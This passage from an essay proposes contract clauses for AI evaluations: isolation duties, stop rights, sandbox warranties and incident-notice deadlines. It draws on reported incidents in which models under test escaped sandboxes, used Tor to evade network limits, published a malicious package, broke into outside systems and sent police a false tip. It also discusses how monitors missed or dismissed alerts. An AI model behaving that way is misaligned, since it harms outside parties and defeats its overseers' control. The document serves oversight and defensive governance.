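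Duties of result therefore suit things that the owner controls and can check in minutes, such as whether the connection is closed, the keys are outside, the scope is in the prompt and the monitor is switched on. A duty of reasonable care suits outcomes that depend on unknown flaws or on the model's ingenuity. Some tasks need both kinds of duty. For example, an evaluator can promise to carry out 20 hours of escape testing, but not to find every weakness. It can promise to end a run within a minute of an alert, but not that the monitor will notice every violation.

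Clients may object that this leaves them unprotected against a clever escape, the event they fear most. Evaluators can reply that a promise to prevent every escape amounts to insurance, which a testing fee does not cover. One compromise is a duty of result with a narrow exception for previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. To use the exception, the evaluator would have to prove that it had completed the escape testing, installed the available fixes and stopped the run on time. Putting that burden on the evaluator is reasonable because it holds most of the records.

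A duty of care also needs a standard to measure it against, and the industry has not yet agreed on one. In August Irregular promised an open white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access, but it appears not to have published one by early December. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce of specialists from developers, evaluators and the security field, set up by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Until such work produces a common standard, the parties can write Anthropic's list into the contract as the minimum that reasonable care requires. They should cite a dated version, since Anthropic plans to keep refining the list, and say who pays if a new version requires more work.

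### Who can stop a run

Both sides should have the right to stop a run. The evaluator can shut down the machines, and the developer can refuse the model's next API request even if the developer cannot see inside the sandbox. Neither step is always enough, because programs the model has already started can keep running after it is cut off, and shutting down the sandbox does not remove what the model has left elsewhere. Once Mythos 5 had published its package on PyPI, for example, outsiders' computers could run the package whether or not the model was still active. A duty to stop should therefore include isolating the machines, preserving the logs and disabling any accounts the model has created.

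The contract should set a time limit for stopping a run, but much of the delay may come before anyone raises the alarm. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the out-of-scope actions had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, which picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. That would be much faster than three days, but it could still be too slow for an attack like the one on PyPI, where 15 real systems ran the package in about an hour. The monitor should end the run automatically, and a person can then decide whether stopping it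 was right.

According to Irregular, most existing classifiers also flag a cyber evaluation's legitimate attacks, so automatic stops will sometimes be wrong. An evaluator with 48 hours to deliver has little time to lose to false alarms, and if each one puts it in breach of its deadline, it has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. The contract can remove that incentive by entitling the evaluator to a deadline extension and payment for the lost time, unless its own breach caused the stop.

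The client's right to stop also needs limits, because a developer could use it to cut short a test that was going badly for its model. The contract could require the developer to give a safety reason in writing, and could allow the evaluator to mention the stop in its report. Restarting should be harder than stopping. OpenAI's models got out again within days of its restart in July. Both sides should have to agree on what caused the stop and what has changed before the model runs again.

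### The dispute over internet access

Some evaluators think that certain tests need internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may not reflect the threat. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that a benchmark has to get as close as possible to the actual threat scenario. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) makes the same point and adds that if a test misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release a model that it should have held back, while a test that is too strict may lead to needless restrictions.

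The main argument against live testing is that outsiders bear the risk without having agreed to it, and may never learn that a test happened. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there may be victims nobody knows about. Claims Journal notes that security firms have long studied malware in sealed sandboxes to avoid harming outsiders. An open connection can also make a test less accurate, because a model that can search the web may find the answers, as Kimi K3 did.

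Irregular has a commercial interest in realistic testing, but its argument still deserves serious consideration. The incidents in its own environment do not settle the matter, because nobody had planned for those models to be online or was supervising them as if they were. AISI's tests are better evidence because the open connection was deliberate. Nobody was monitoring those runs live, so the number that went out of scope is strong evidence against unsupervised access but weaker evidence about access with a monitor that can block an action.

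Evaluators can often avoid the choice by copying what the model needs into the sandbox. In AISI's tests, a local copy of the tools the models needed might have been enough. A simulated internet is harder to build, and a convincing one may give models better grounds for mistaking the real internet for a replica. Anthropic's research model attacked real systems after concluding that it was on a full replica of the internet.

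Practice has been moving toward stricter isolation. Open internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests, but staff must now justify it each time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October, Anthropic went further and cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop unwanted behaviour, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA hasta poder garantizar* (2026). It had previously done so only for some of the riskiest cyber evaluations.

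The October decision followed a review of milder incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Europa Press reports that in one case Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Isolation may still matter outside hacking tests. The August requirements cover partners' cyber-related evaluations, so a client that wants a sealed environment for other tests has to ask for it in the contract.

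### What an approved exception should contain

The August requirements allow exceptions. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. A contract can include a short form for the parties to record this assessment for each exception.

The form should begin with written consent from a named person on each side who has authority over security, and the reason an offline copy would not be enough. This consent applies only between the client and the evaluator, so it does not permit the model to attack anyone else's system. The evaluator must still check that the listed sites allow automated use. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in AISI's tests had broken its terms of service.

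The form should then list the allowed destinations and require all others to be blocked. Blocking only known dangers is weaker, as AISI found when an agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. The form should also specify what the model may do at each destination, because a site that offers useful downloads may also let the model open accounts, post messages or submit code. The evaluator should enforce those limits through the network where it can.

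Live supervision means that a named person watches the run with a working monitor and has the authority to stop it without asking anyone. Before the connection opens, the parties should test the monitor by triggering a harmless violation. If a run lasts 30 hours, as some of the Claude runs did, the form also needs a rota of supervisors.

The exception should have an end date, after which the connection closes automatically. It should also lapse if the model changes, so that nobody relies, as AISI did, on a judgement made about a weaker model. A completed form might read as follows.

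> *Illustrative exception:* "During the runs on 3 and 4 March, the Model may download files from the two package servers listed below. It may not upload files, create accounts or send messages. The supervisor named below shall watch every run and may stop it at any time. This permission ends at 18:00 on 4 March, or earlier if either party changes the Model, the prompt or the network."

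## What can an evaluator truthfully promise about its sandbox?

A duty to keep the model isolated covers what the evaluator does. Before handing over a model without its usual safeguards, the client will probably also want a statement about the sandbox itself. An evaluator can easily sign one that is honest but wrong. The earliest incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 dated from April, but Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until late July. Between April and late July, someone at Irregular could have sincerely but wrongly stated that the network was sealed.

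### Four kinds of promise

An absolute promise covers the state of the sandbox, whatever anybody knew about it.

> "The Evaluation Environment is secure, and the Model cannot reach any system outside it."

A knowledge-qualified promise covers only the defects that the evaluator knows about.

> "So far as the Evaluator is aware, the Evaluation Environment has no defect that would let the Model reach an outside system."

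A process promise covers the checks that the evaluator has carried out.

> "The Evaluator has completed the connection test and the escape test in Schedule 2 and has given the Client the results."

A conformity promise compares the sandbox with a written description.

> "The Evaluation Environment matches the configuration in Schedule 1."

The table applies these promises to an open connection that nobody noticed, as in Irregular's tests, and to an escape through an unknown software flaw, as in OpenAI's.

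| Promise | Open connection | Unknown flaw | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Breach | Breach | A claim without having to prove fault |
| Knowledge-qualified | No breach, unless "aware" includes what a reasonable search would have found | No breach | Usually nothing, but possibly a fraud claim if somebody knew |
| Process | Breach if the evaluator skipped a listed check | No breach if the evaluator did the checks | A claim if the missing check would have caught the problem |
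| Conformity | Breach if the schedule describes a closed network | No breach if the settings match | A claim for losses that the mismatch caused |

The absolute promise is best for the client, but no evaluator can know that it is true, because nobody can test for an undiscovered flaw. A legal commentary on JD Supra makes a similar point about security firms in general, which may find it impossible to guarantee protection against criminal hackers. An evaluator could still sign and accept the risk of being wrong, but it would be stating as fact something it could not check.

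The value of a knowledge-qualified promise depends on whose knowledge counts and how hard they have to look. The director who signs the contract may not know about a connection that an engineer opened, so the clause should name the people whose knowledge counts and require them to make reasonable enquiries. Even a serious search can miss things. Anthropic's July search missed its fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, METR (2026) worded a similar statement about its own evaluations carefully, saying that it had done an initial scan and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, so a client could see how far METR had looked.

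An evaluator can also learn more about its sandbox during a job. OpenAI's staff noticed some unexpected internet access in late May. An outside evaluator that had seen the same signs could hardly have stated in July that it knew of no defect, even though the flaw was new to everyone.

An evaluator fully controls whether it keeps a process promise, but the promise is only as useful as its list of checks. Anthropic thinks careful validation of every internet path would have helped expose the open connection sooner. If the list had included that check, Irregular would probably have either found the connection or broken its promise. But Irregular might have completed every check and still missed the connection if the list had covered only the firewall's settings.

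A conformity promise depends on the schedule in the same way. If the schedule doesn't mention outgoing traffic, an open connection does not breach the promise, regardless of what the model is told in its prompt. If the schedule describes a result, such as "The network has no route to the internet", an unknown flaw can make that description false. A description of a setting, such as "The firewall blocks all outgoing connections except to these two addresses", stays true even when a model finds a way round the firewall. If the parties have agreed to excuse the evaluator for unknown flaws, the schedule should therefore describe settings. Otherwise the warranty may make the evaluator liable for those flaws anyway.

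An evaluator can reasonably give the process and conformity promises without qualification. It can also promise that it knows of no undisclosed defects, so that it cannot stay silent about one it has found. The client then has no warranty claim for a flaw the evaluator did not know about. A client that wants compensation for that risk should negotiate it openly as an indemnity or insurance, since calling the sandbox "secure" does not make it safer.

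### Why the promise has to be renewed

A statement about a sandbox that is true when the contract is signed can be false by run 5,000. An engineer may open a connection to install software and forget to close it, or somebody may register a web domain that matches a fictional company. Irregular says its experiments often use different parameters and that its environments can change over time.

METR had a similar problem in May 2026, though it involved attackers rather than a model under test. A bug in a public query service could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR took the service offline during the first days of an attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An honest statement that the service was offline would have become false within the week.

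One solution is a continuing warranty, under which the evaluator promises at signing that the sandbox will match the schedule throughout the job. This protects the client but doesn't set a time for the evaluator to check the sandbox. The evaluator can fix this by repeating the promise before each evaluation, as Anthropic's requirement to verify the configuration every time already implies. Sellers of companies often do the same, repeating their statements on the day the sale completes because things may have changed since signing.

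> *Illustrative confirmation:* "By starting a batch, the Evaluator warrants that every sandbox in it has passed the connection test within the past hour, that the Evaluation Environment matches Schedule 1, and that the people named in Schedule 3 know of no later change."

Checking sandboxes takes time, which matters given Irregular's turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. A connection test that takes a script 30 seconds would add very little to a run that lasts for hours, and the script can test many sandboxes at once. If the evaluator divides 5,000 runs into ten batches and an engineer spends half an hour signing off each batch, the total is five hours, or about a tenth of a 48-hour job. That is noticeable, but it seems modest compared with an incident that stops all testing, as Anthropic's did.

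If a run lasts more than a day, a connection test done at the start could be badly out of date by the end, so the script should repeat the test during long runs. The evaluator also needs to be able to withhold its confirmation without penalty while it investigates a doubtful result, just as it needs extra time after a false alarm.

### What the client should promise in return

The evaluator can only build a suitable sandbox if it knows what will run inside it. The client should therefore promise to describe accurately the model's known capabilities and any occasion when the model or its predecessors went out of scope. Anthropic says its earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, had already described the biased reasoning and recklessness it blames for the summer's incidents. Evaluators could have read them, but a passage in a long public document is much less useful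 than a direct warning about the model they are about to receive.

Developers may object that this information is commercially sensitive, or that the evaluation exists to find out what the model can do. But they have shared sensitive information before. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models internally. The second objection is stronger, so the client's promise also has to be limited to what it knows. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so an honest disclosure in the spring would have omitted it. The clause could require the client to search its records of earlier tests before answering, and to update the answer if it learns more.

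Disclosure could also bias the evaluation, because evaluators who know what the developer found may look for the same things. The client can reduce this problem by giving the details to the evaluator's security staff and withholding them from the scorers until scoring is finished.

The client should also list which safeguards are off, because "reduced safeguards" can mean several things and the difference may affect how the evaluator handles the model. METR, for example, puts a public model in a more sensitive category if its safeguards are disabled. If the client replaces the model with a newer version during the evaluation, it should confirm the list again.

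The prompt's accuracy is harder to warrant, because the client may write the prompt without being able to see the network it describes. If the client warrants that the prompt is accurate, an open connection on the evaluator's machines could put the client in breach. The simplest solution is for the client to promise that the prompt matches Schedule 1 and for the evaluator to promise that the sandbox does. The evaluator is then in breach if the schedule specifies a closed network and a connection is open, and the client is in breach if the schedule allows internet access and the prompt states that there is none. Matching the prompt to the sandbox might also make the model safer, since Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said that it did have internet access.

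### What evidence can support these promises

Clients often ask for a security certification. METR has a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an auditor assesses whether a company's security controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. In a description dated February 2026, METR listed some of the controls behind its certification and warned that its measures could change. Staff must log in with phishing-resistant credentials, only approved software can run on METR's computers, and researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to use. METR also has security tests and audits at least once a year.

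The following month, an attacker stole a METR API key and used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. A researcher had put an app on a personal cloud server, protected by a Google login, but a flaw in the app silently turned off the login. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its key, then used the key for three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations regularly produce heavy usage and strange errors. It also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

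METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in this incident or in the May attack, and it deserves credit for publishing so much detail. But a warranty that it held a SOC 2 Type I report would have remained true throughout both incidents. Such a report is evidence that an organisation takes security seriously, but only weak evidence that a particular server was secure in a given week.

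Certificates like this also mostly address a different risk. METR's published controls keep outsiders from getting a developer's secrets, whereas an isolation promise is meant to stop the developer's model from harming third parties. An organisation can protect secrets well and still isolate models poorly. In April 2026, Anthropic began a large effort to strengthen its own defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later acknowledged that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

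The same limitation applies to the framework that RUSI published in May 2026, which draws on three workshops and input from 39 experts. It suggests useful contract terms, including an assessment of the evaluator's security before it gets access, joint security standards, notice of breaches, and access that expires. However, the framework is mainly about people stealing, misusing or accidentally exposing a model. It expressly puts the model's own misbehaviour outside its main focus, and it predates the July disclosures. An evaluator could pass the recommended assessment with an open connection in its sandbox. The framework assigns every control to the developer or to both parties jointly, although the evaluator often runs the network. It would require evaluators to tell developers about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, but it lists no matching duty for developers to warn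 evaluators.

Outside testing gives more direct evidence if the testers try to get out of the sandbox as well as into it. Its main weakness is that it covers only what the testers examined on the days they examined it. An independent researcher, not one of METR's regular audits, found the bug in METR's query service, and METR paid a reward for the report. Evaluators could likewise invite outsiders to look for ways out of a copy of the sandbox that contains no client's model.

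An audit right lets the client inspect the evaluator's systems and records for itself. This is difficult when the evaluator also works for the client's competitors, as Irregular does. METR uses code names even internally to hide which developer's model it is testing, and a client's auditor with free access could discover the developer's identity. The parties can limit the audit to the environment used for that client, or appoint an independent auditor who reports only whether the evaluator kept its promises.

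An evaluator would naturally use configuration records to support a conformity promise. The records should identify the exact version of each setting and who approved it, and the evaluator should store them where the model cannot change them. But they show only what engineers intended. METR's researcher, for example, had set up a login that was not working. In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues examined a message board that the agents had improvised, which no configuration file would have listed. The client therefore also needs live test results.

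The client must be able to check whatever evidence the parties choose. According to The Record, Alan Woodward criticised Irregular's August account because it gave no dates, no named owners for its corrective measures and no criteria for verifying them. A warranty with the same gaps would be hard to enforce.

### When a statement turns out to be false

Suppose a client pays $200,000 for an evaluation, discovers that the network was open, discards the results and pays another firm $260,000 to repeat the work. If the evaluator broke a promise, a court will generally try to put the client where it would have been if the evaluator had kept that promise. The client should have had a valid evaluation for $200,000, so it can claim the $260,000 replacement cost, subject to any cap, without showing that the evaluator was dishonest.

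If a false statement persuaded the client to sign, the client may instead be able to undo the contract and recover its $200,000. It has to show that it relied on the statement, which is difficult if its own engineers already knew about the connection. For fraud, it must usually also show that the evaluator knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Proving fraud can allow the client to recover further losses, and a liability cap may not protect a party from its own fraud. English law is stricter. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party that made a false statement before signing generally has to pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A log of passed connection tests would help an evaluator prove this.

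A confirmation renewed before run 5,000 cannot have persuaded the client to sign the contract weeks earlier, so a false one is unlikely to justify undoing the whole agreement. The contract should therefore make each confirmation a separate warranty. If a script issues a false confirmation because of a bug, the evaluator has probably breached that warranty without committing fraud. An engineer who signs off a batch without opening the log is at greater risk of a fraud claim.

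Court remedies are also slow for a job that lasts three days. The contract can give the client quicker ones, such as the right to reject the results and have the evaluator fix the sandbox and repeat the affected runs at its own expense.

Security firms have faced lawsuits over statements like these. Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, hired the security firm Trustwave in October 2013 after a breach that exposed the card details of as many as 300,000 customers. According to Affinity's complaint, as quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2016), Trustwave "represented" at the end of its work that the breach was "contained". A few months later, Ernst & Young told Affinity that its systems still had malware. SecurityWeek reported that Affinity also alleged Trustwave had examined only a small subset of its systems, and that Trustwave disputed the claims.

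In September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let much of the case proceed. Affinity could pursue claims for breach of contract, fraud and fraudulent inducement, as well as constructive fraud, which rested on a "special relationship" because Trustwave had claimed specialised knowledge (Trader, 2016, *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row*). The judge dismissed the claims for gross negligence, negligent misrepresentation and breach of an implied promise of fair dealing. The judge gave Affinity 21 days to amend its complaint (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 2016, *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*), and Affinity did so on 21 October (Mealey's, 2016). Public reports do not make clear how the case ended.

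The ruling shows that a client can sue a security assessor for a false statement and a broken promise in the same case. The court did not decide whether Trustwave had said anything false or done poor work, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. It also did not decide whether Nevada or Delaware law applied. Saikali, a defence lawyer quoted by Law360, warned companies to think twice before blaming their losses on forensics firms.

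An AI evaluator may find it harder to defend a false statement than Trustwave did, because an evaluator often builds and runs the sandbox it describes, while Trustwave was investigating a customer's systems after criminals had broken in. An evaluator can lower the risk of making a false statement if its reports and sales material give specific test results, such as "the connection test found no open route at 09:00 on 3 March", instead of using words like "contained".

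## When must each side report that a model has gone out of scope?

A false statement about a sandbox does less damage if somebody notices the problem early and tells the people who can act on it. A contract's notice clause sets out what a party must report, to whom and by when. In a model evaluation, both sides need to give notice because each can see things the other cannot. Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts, while AISI found its incidents through unusual network traffic.

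A notice clause is easier to apply if it names four events of increasing seriousness and gives each its own deadline. An ordinary clause might require notice of any "security incident", but a model under evaluation is supposed to break into things, so the parties could spend days arguing about whether an event qualifies.

### Four events to report

No standard timetable exists yet, so the times below are only a suggested starting point.

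| Event | Who must hear | How fast | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tries to leave the scope and a control blocks it | The other party's test lead | At the end of the batch | Number of attempts, run numbers, what blocked them |
| Somebody finds an unexpected connection | The other party's security contact; other clients using the same environment | 4 hours; 24 hours for other clients | How long it may have been open, which runs it affects, whether it is now closed |
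| The model contacts a real system outside the scope | The other party; the system's owner | 4 hours; 24 hours for the owner | Times, addresses, actions, and any accounts or credentials the model used |
| Somebody confirms harm | The other party, the owner and any authority the law names | At once by phone, in writing within 24 hours | What the model copied, changed or deleted, and how to undo it |

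A party that finds an unexpected connection should report it quickly even if no model has used it, because a model might use it in the next run. If the parties have approved some internet access, only contact beyond that approval requires notice. For example, downloading a tool from a permitted site would not require notice, but opening an account there would.

The duty to report should begin when a party has reason to believe that an event has happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise state AI laws for making reporting depend on facts that often emerge only from an investigation. A contract that required notice only of a "confirmed compromise" would have the same flaw.

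The first notice should describe only what somebody has observed and leave the causes to a fuller report, perhaps two weeks later. Anthropic later revised its July explanation and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis. The contract should say that giving notice is not an admission of fault. Otherwise an evaluator that fears a claim may wait for its lawyers before warning anyone.

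### Early alerts and false alarms

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of runs. A job of 5,000 runs would then produce 50 false alarms in two or three days but, at the rate Irregular reports, fewer than 0.5 real incidents on average. If the evaluator had to phone the client about every flag, it would make at least 100 calls for each real incident, and the people answering would soon stop taking the calls seriously.

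The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real warning as normal behaviour for a hacking test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for ways in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

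The parties can avoid much of this problem by basing the urgent deadlines on which systems the model reaches rather than how aggressively it behaves. A port sweep of a fictional company's network is part of the exercise, but in a sealed test any connection to a public address is out of scope, and a simple rule can detect it with few false alarms. Reports of blocked attempts can usually wait until the end of the batch, but a sudden rise in their number, or a method nobody has seen before, should trigger the four-hour deadline.

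OpenAI is now writing severity-based triggers for its own staff, covering attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of outsiders' security controls. It is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if the person on call does not respond promptly to an alert. A contract could similarly require the run to end if nobody acknowledges an urgent notice within, say, 30 minutes.

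### When does the clock start?

Anthropic's July timeline is a useful test of these deadlines. It found signs of internet access on Thursday 23 July, the day its review began. It identified the three incidents on Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday, three days before it published.

Three days from identification to notice, over a weekend, is reasonably quick. But under the four-hour deadline for unexpected connections, Irregular would probably have received notice on 23 July, four days earlier. That could have mattered to Irregular's other clients if their models were running in the same environment, but it is not publicly known whether any were.

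The delay before anyone noticed was much longer.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that Anthropic found in July | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | GitHub by 4 August |

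The earliest of Anthropic's July incidents went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. A 24-hour deadline would have brought the notice on Saturday instead of Monday, while a thorough monthly search of the logs might have brought it in May. A contract whose deadline runs from "discovery" therefore also needs to require log searches, because a company that never reads its logs would never trigger the deadline.

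Discovery can also be hard to date. In OpenAI's case, it could mean late May, when staff noticed unexpected internet access; 27 June, when the port sweep set off an alert; or 5 July, when responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI says it discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July.

The choice of date could have mattered in practice. On 26 May, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. But if OpenAI had been obliged to trace where the unexpected connection led, Hugging Face might have been warned more than six weeks before the break-in.

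> *Illustrative clause:* "A party discovers an event when a person named in Schedule 3 has reason to believe that it has happened, or when the reviews in Schedule 4 would have revealed it if properly carried out, whichever is earlier."

The second half of this clause can punish honest mistakes, and evaluators may object to that, but it does so only where a party skipped a review it had agreed to do or did it badly. If the party completed the listed reviews properly and they could not have found the problem, the notice period would not have started.

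### What the duty to look requires

Schedule 4 should say which runs to check, how, and by when. Anthropic admits that before July it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Sampling is likely to miss rare incidents. A party that reviews a random tenth of its runs has a 10% chance of catching an incident confined to one run, and only about a 34% chance if the incident is spread over four runs, as the one involving Opus 4.7 was.

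It is better to scan every run for something simple, such as public network addresses, and then look closely at the results, as Anthropic did in its wider search. An evaluator could scan its network logs this way within a day of finishing each batch, and a person could read whatever the automated review could not explain.

The duty to report should also cover old runs. Anthropic searched its old runs only after OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI is now auditing its past evaluations too. A contract could require both parties to begin a new search of their stored runs within five working days of a credible report of a new kind of failure. The duties to search and to give notice of the findings must survive the end of the contract, since a three-day evaluation will be long over when such a report arrives.

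### Records that make notice useful

Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that published a list of questions about these incidents in August 2026, warns that "Logs no one queries are archaeology." Logs must also be kept long enough to be searched. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, so the evidence could have been deleted under a six-month retention period. Twelve months seems a sensible minimum for keeping logs.

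The parties should keep everything they would need to reconstruct a run. For example, in a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for the model's full instructions, complete transcripts and a time-stamped account of events from the first anomalous action to the final fix. It also asked when Meta contacted Irregular and when Meta notified the outside organisation. A developer would struggle to answer all of this from its own records, since the evaluator normally holds the network logs. The contract should therefore require each side to give the other the relevant records within a working day of an urgent notice.

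Irregular wants the rules for sharing transcripts settled in advance. Developers may be reluctant to hand over a model's raw reasoning, which could help a rival copy the model. Transcripts may also contain passwords or personal data that the model took from an outsider. The contract can limit access to a few named investigators and allow redactions, as long as the times, actions and network addresses remain readable.

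An urgent notice should also suspend automatic deletion and stop anyone from rebuilding a machine before copying its contents. Preserved files helped OpenAI's responders on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. When they contacted Hugging Face, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These details were much more useful than a vague warning about "unusual activity" would have been, because they let the two companies see that they were probably investigating the same attack.

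Outside investigators need access too. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. Broad access can help even before the investigators start work. Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR. An agreement between a developer and an investigator does not bind the evaluator, so the evaluation contract should oblige both the developer and the evaluator to cooperate with an independent investigator.

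The contract should also stop either side from withholding the underlying facts by claiming legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. OpenAI used outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. This arrangement is common but can lead to disputes about what a company must share. The parties could agree that their lawyers' analysis stays private but that logs and transcripts must be shared.

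### Who warns the outsiders?

Lowenstein Sandler asks organisations whether they could detect an incident without notice from whoever caused it, and whether their logs would distinguish an AI agent from routine automated traffic. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into apparently could not have detected the incident without such notice.

The firm also asks whether an organisation's agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that spread from a vendor's environment to the organisation's, including when the organisation has no part in the vendor relationship. For example, a hospital that buys a developer's AI product could ask the developer to warn it if any model under test gets into the hospital's systems.

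This would not help a small company that buys nothing from the developer, so the evaluation contract should itself require a warning to any affected outsider. The developer is usually best placed to send the warning because it holds the transcripts of what its model did. If it has not done so within 24 hours, the evaluator should have both the right and the duty to send it. The outsider normally cannot enforce this promise unless the contract allows it to, but the client and the evaluator can enforce it against each other.

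If the outsider is hard to reach or may mistake the warning for a scam, the contract should allow the sender to go through the company that hosts the affected system or a national cybersecurity agency. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with. Anthropic gave the team that runs PyPI technical details to help it identify the malicious package.

A company that worries about causing needless alarm with incomplete facts has good reason to keep its first warning short, but not to delay it. If a model has taken a working password, the outsider needs to change it before anyone knows why the model took it.

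### One evaluator, several rival developers

Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July and notified OpenAI on 29 July, which is fairly quick for a warning between competitors' projects. AISI took longer. It detected the activity in its tests on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, a day before both organisations published their accounts. OpenAI could have spent those six days checking whether GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved similarly in other tests.

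Confidentiality can easily cause this kind of delay. If an evaluator learns of a fault in its environment from one client's transcripts, an ordinary confidentiality clause may require it to get that client's consent before telling anyone else, and the client may want to finish its own investigation first. The client cannot easily warn the evaluator's other clients because it may not know who they are. There is no public evidence that confidentiality delayed Irregular's private warnings, although the company held back its public account until its clients had commented.

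When a shared environment has a fault, the evaluator should immediately pause every client's runs there. Pausing them reveals nothing confidential, so the evaluator need not wait for anyone's consent. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Each client still needs a warning because it has to search its own past runs.

> *Illustrative exception:* "Nothing in this Agreement prevents the Evaluator from promptly warning another client, or anyone whose systems may be at risk, about a fault in the Evaluation Environment. The Evaluator shall give such a warning within 24 hours of discovering the fault. The warning may describe the fault, its dates, and how to detect and stop it. It shall not identify the Client, the Model or any test result, unless the recipient needs that information to protect itself. The Evaluator shall send the Client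 a copy but need not wait for the Client's consent."

Clients may object that their rivals might guess who they are, because only a few companies build such models. But a rival would learn only that a competitor had used the same faulty environment, and without the warning the rival's own model might stay connected to the internet. The client can also use its copy to check that the evaluator disclosed no more than the clause allows.

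Developers could also share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, where members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But it is unclear how the agreement works in practice, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The evaluator's own contracts still need an exception, because the evaluator may be the only organisation that knows which clients used the faulty environment.

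The evaluator must also report each incident separately. As Alan Woodward told The Record, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." One open connection may have let several models attack different targets, and each client needs to know what its own model did. If several developers' models attacked the same website, its owner needs one account that covers all of them, which the evaluator is best placed to assemble.

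### How contract deadlines fit the law

A contract can require faster notice than the law does, but it cannot extend a legal deadline. The main rules differ in who must report and whether they cover tests of unreleased models.

| Rule | In force | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does it reach tests of unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In principle, but it probably misses most break-ins |
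| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developer, to the state | 72 hours | As in California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Developer, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Unclear |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 2018 | The organisation responsible for the data, to its regulator | 72 hours | Yes, if the model exposes personal data |
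| California's data-breach law | 30-day limit since 1 January 2026 | The business whose data the breach exposed, to the people affected | 30 days | Yes, if the model takes certain personal data |

SB 53, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires frontier model developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The difficulty is that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury, as Arnold and Llerena explain. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

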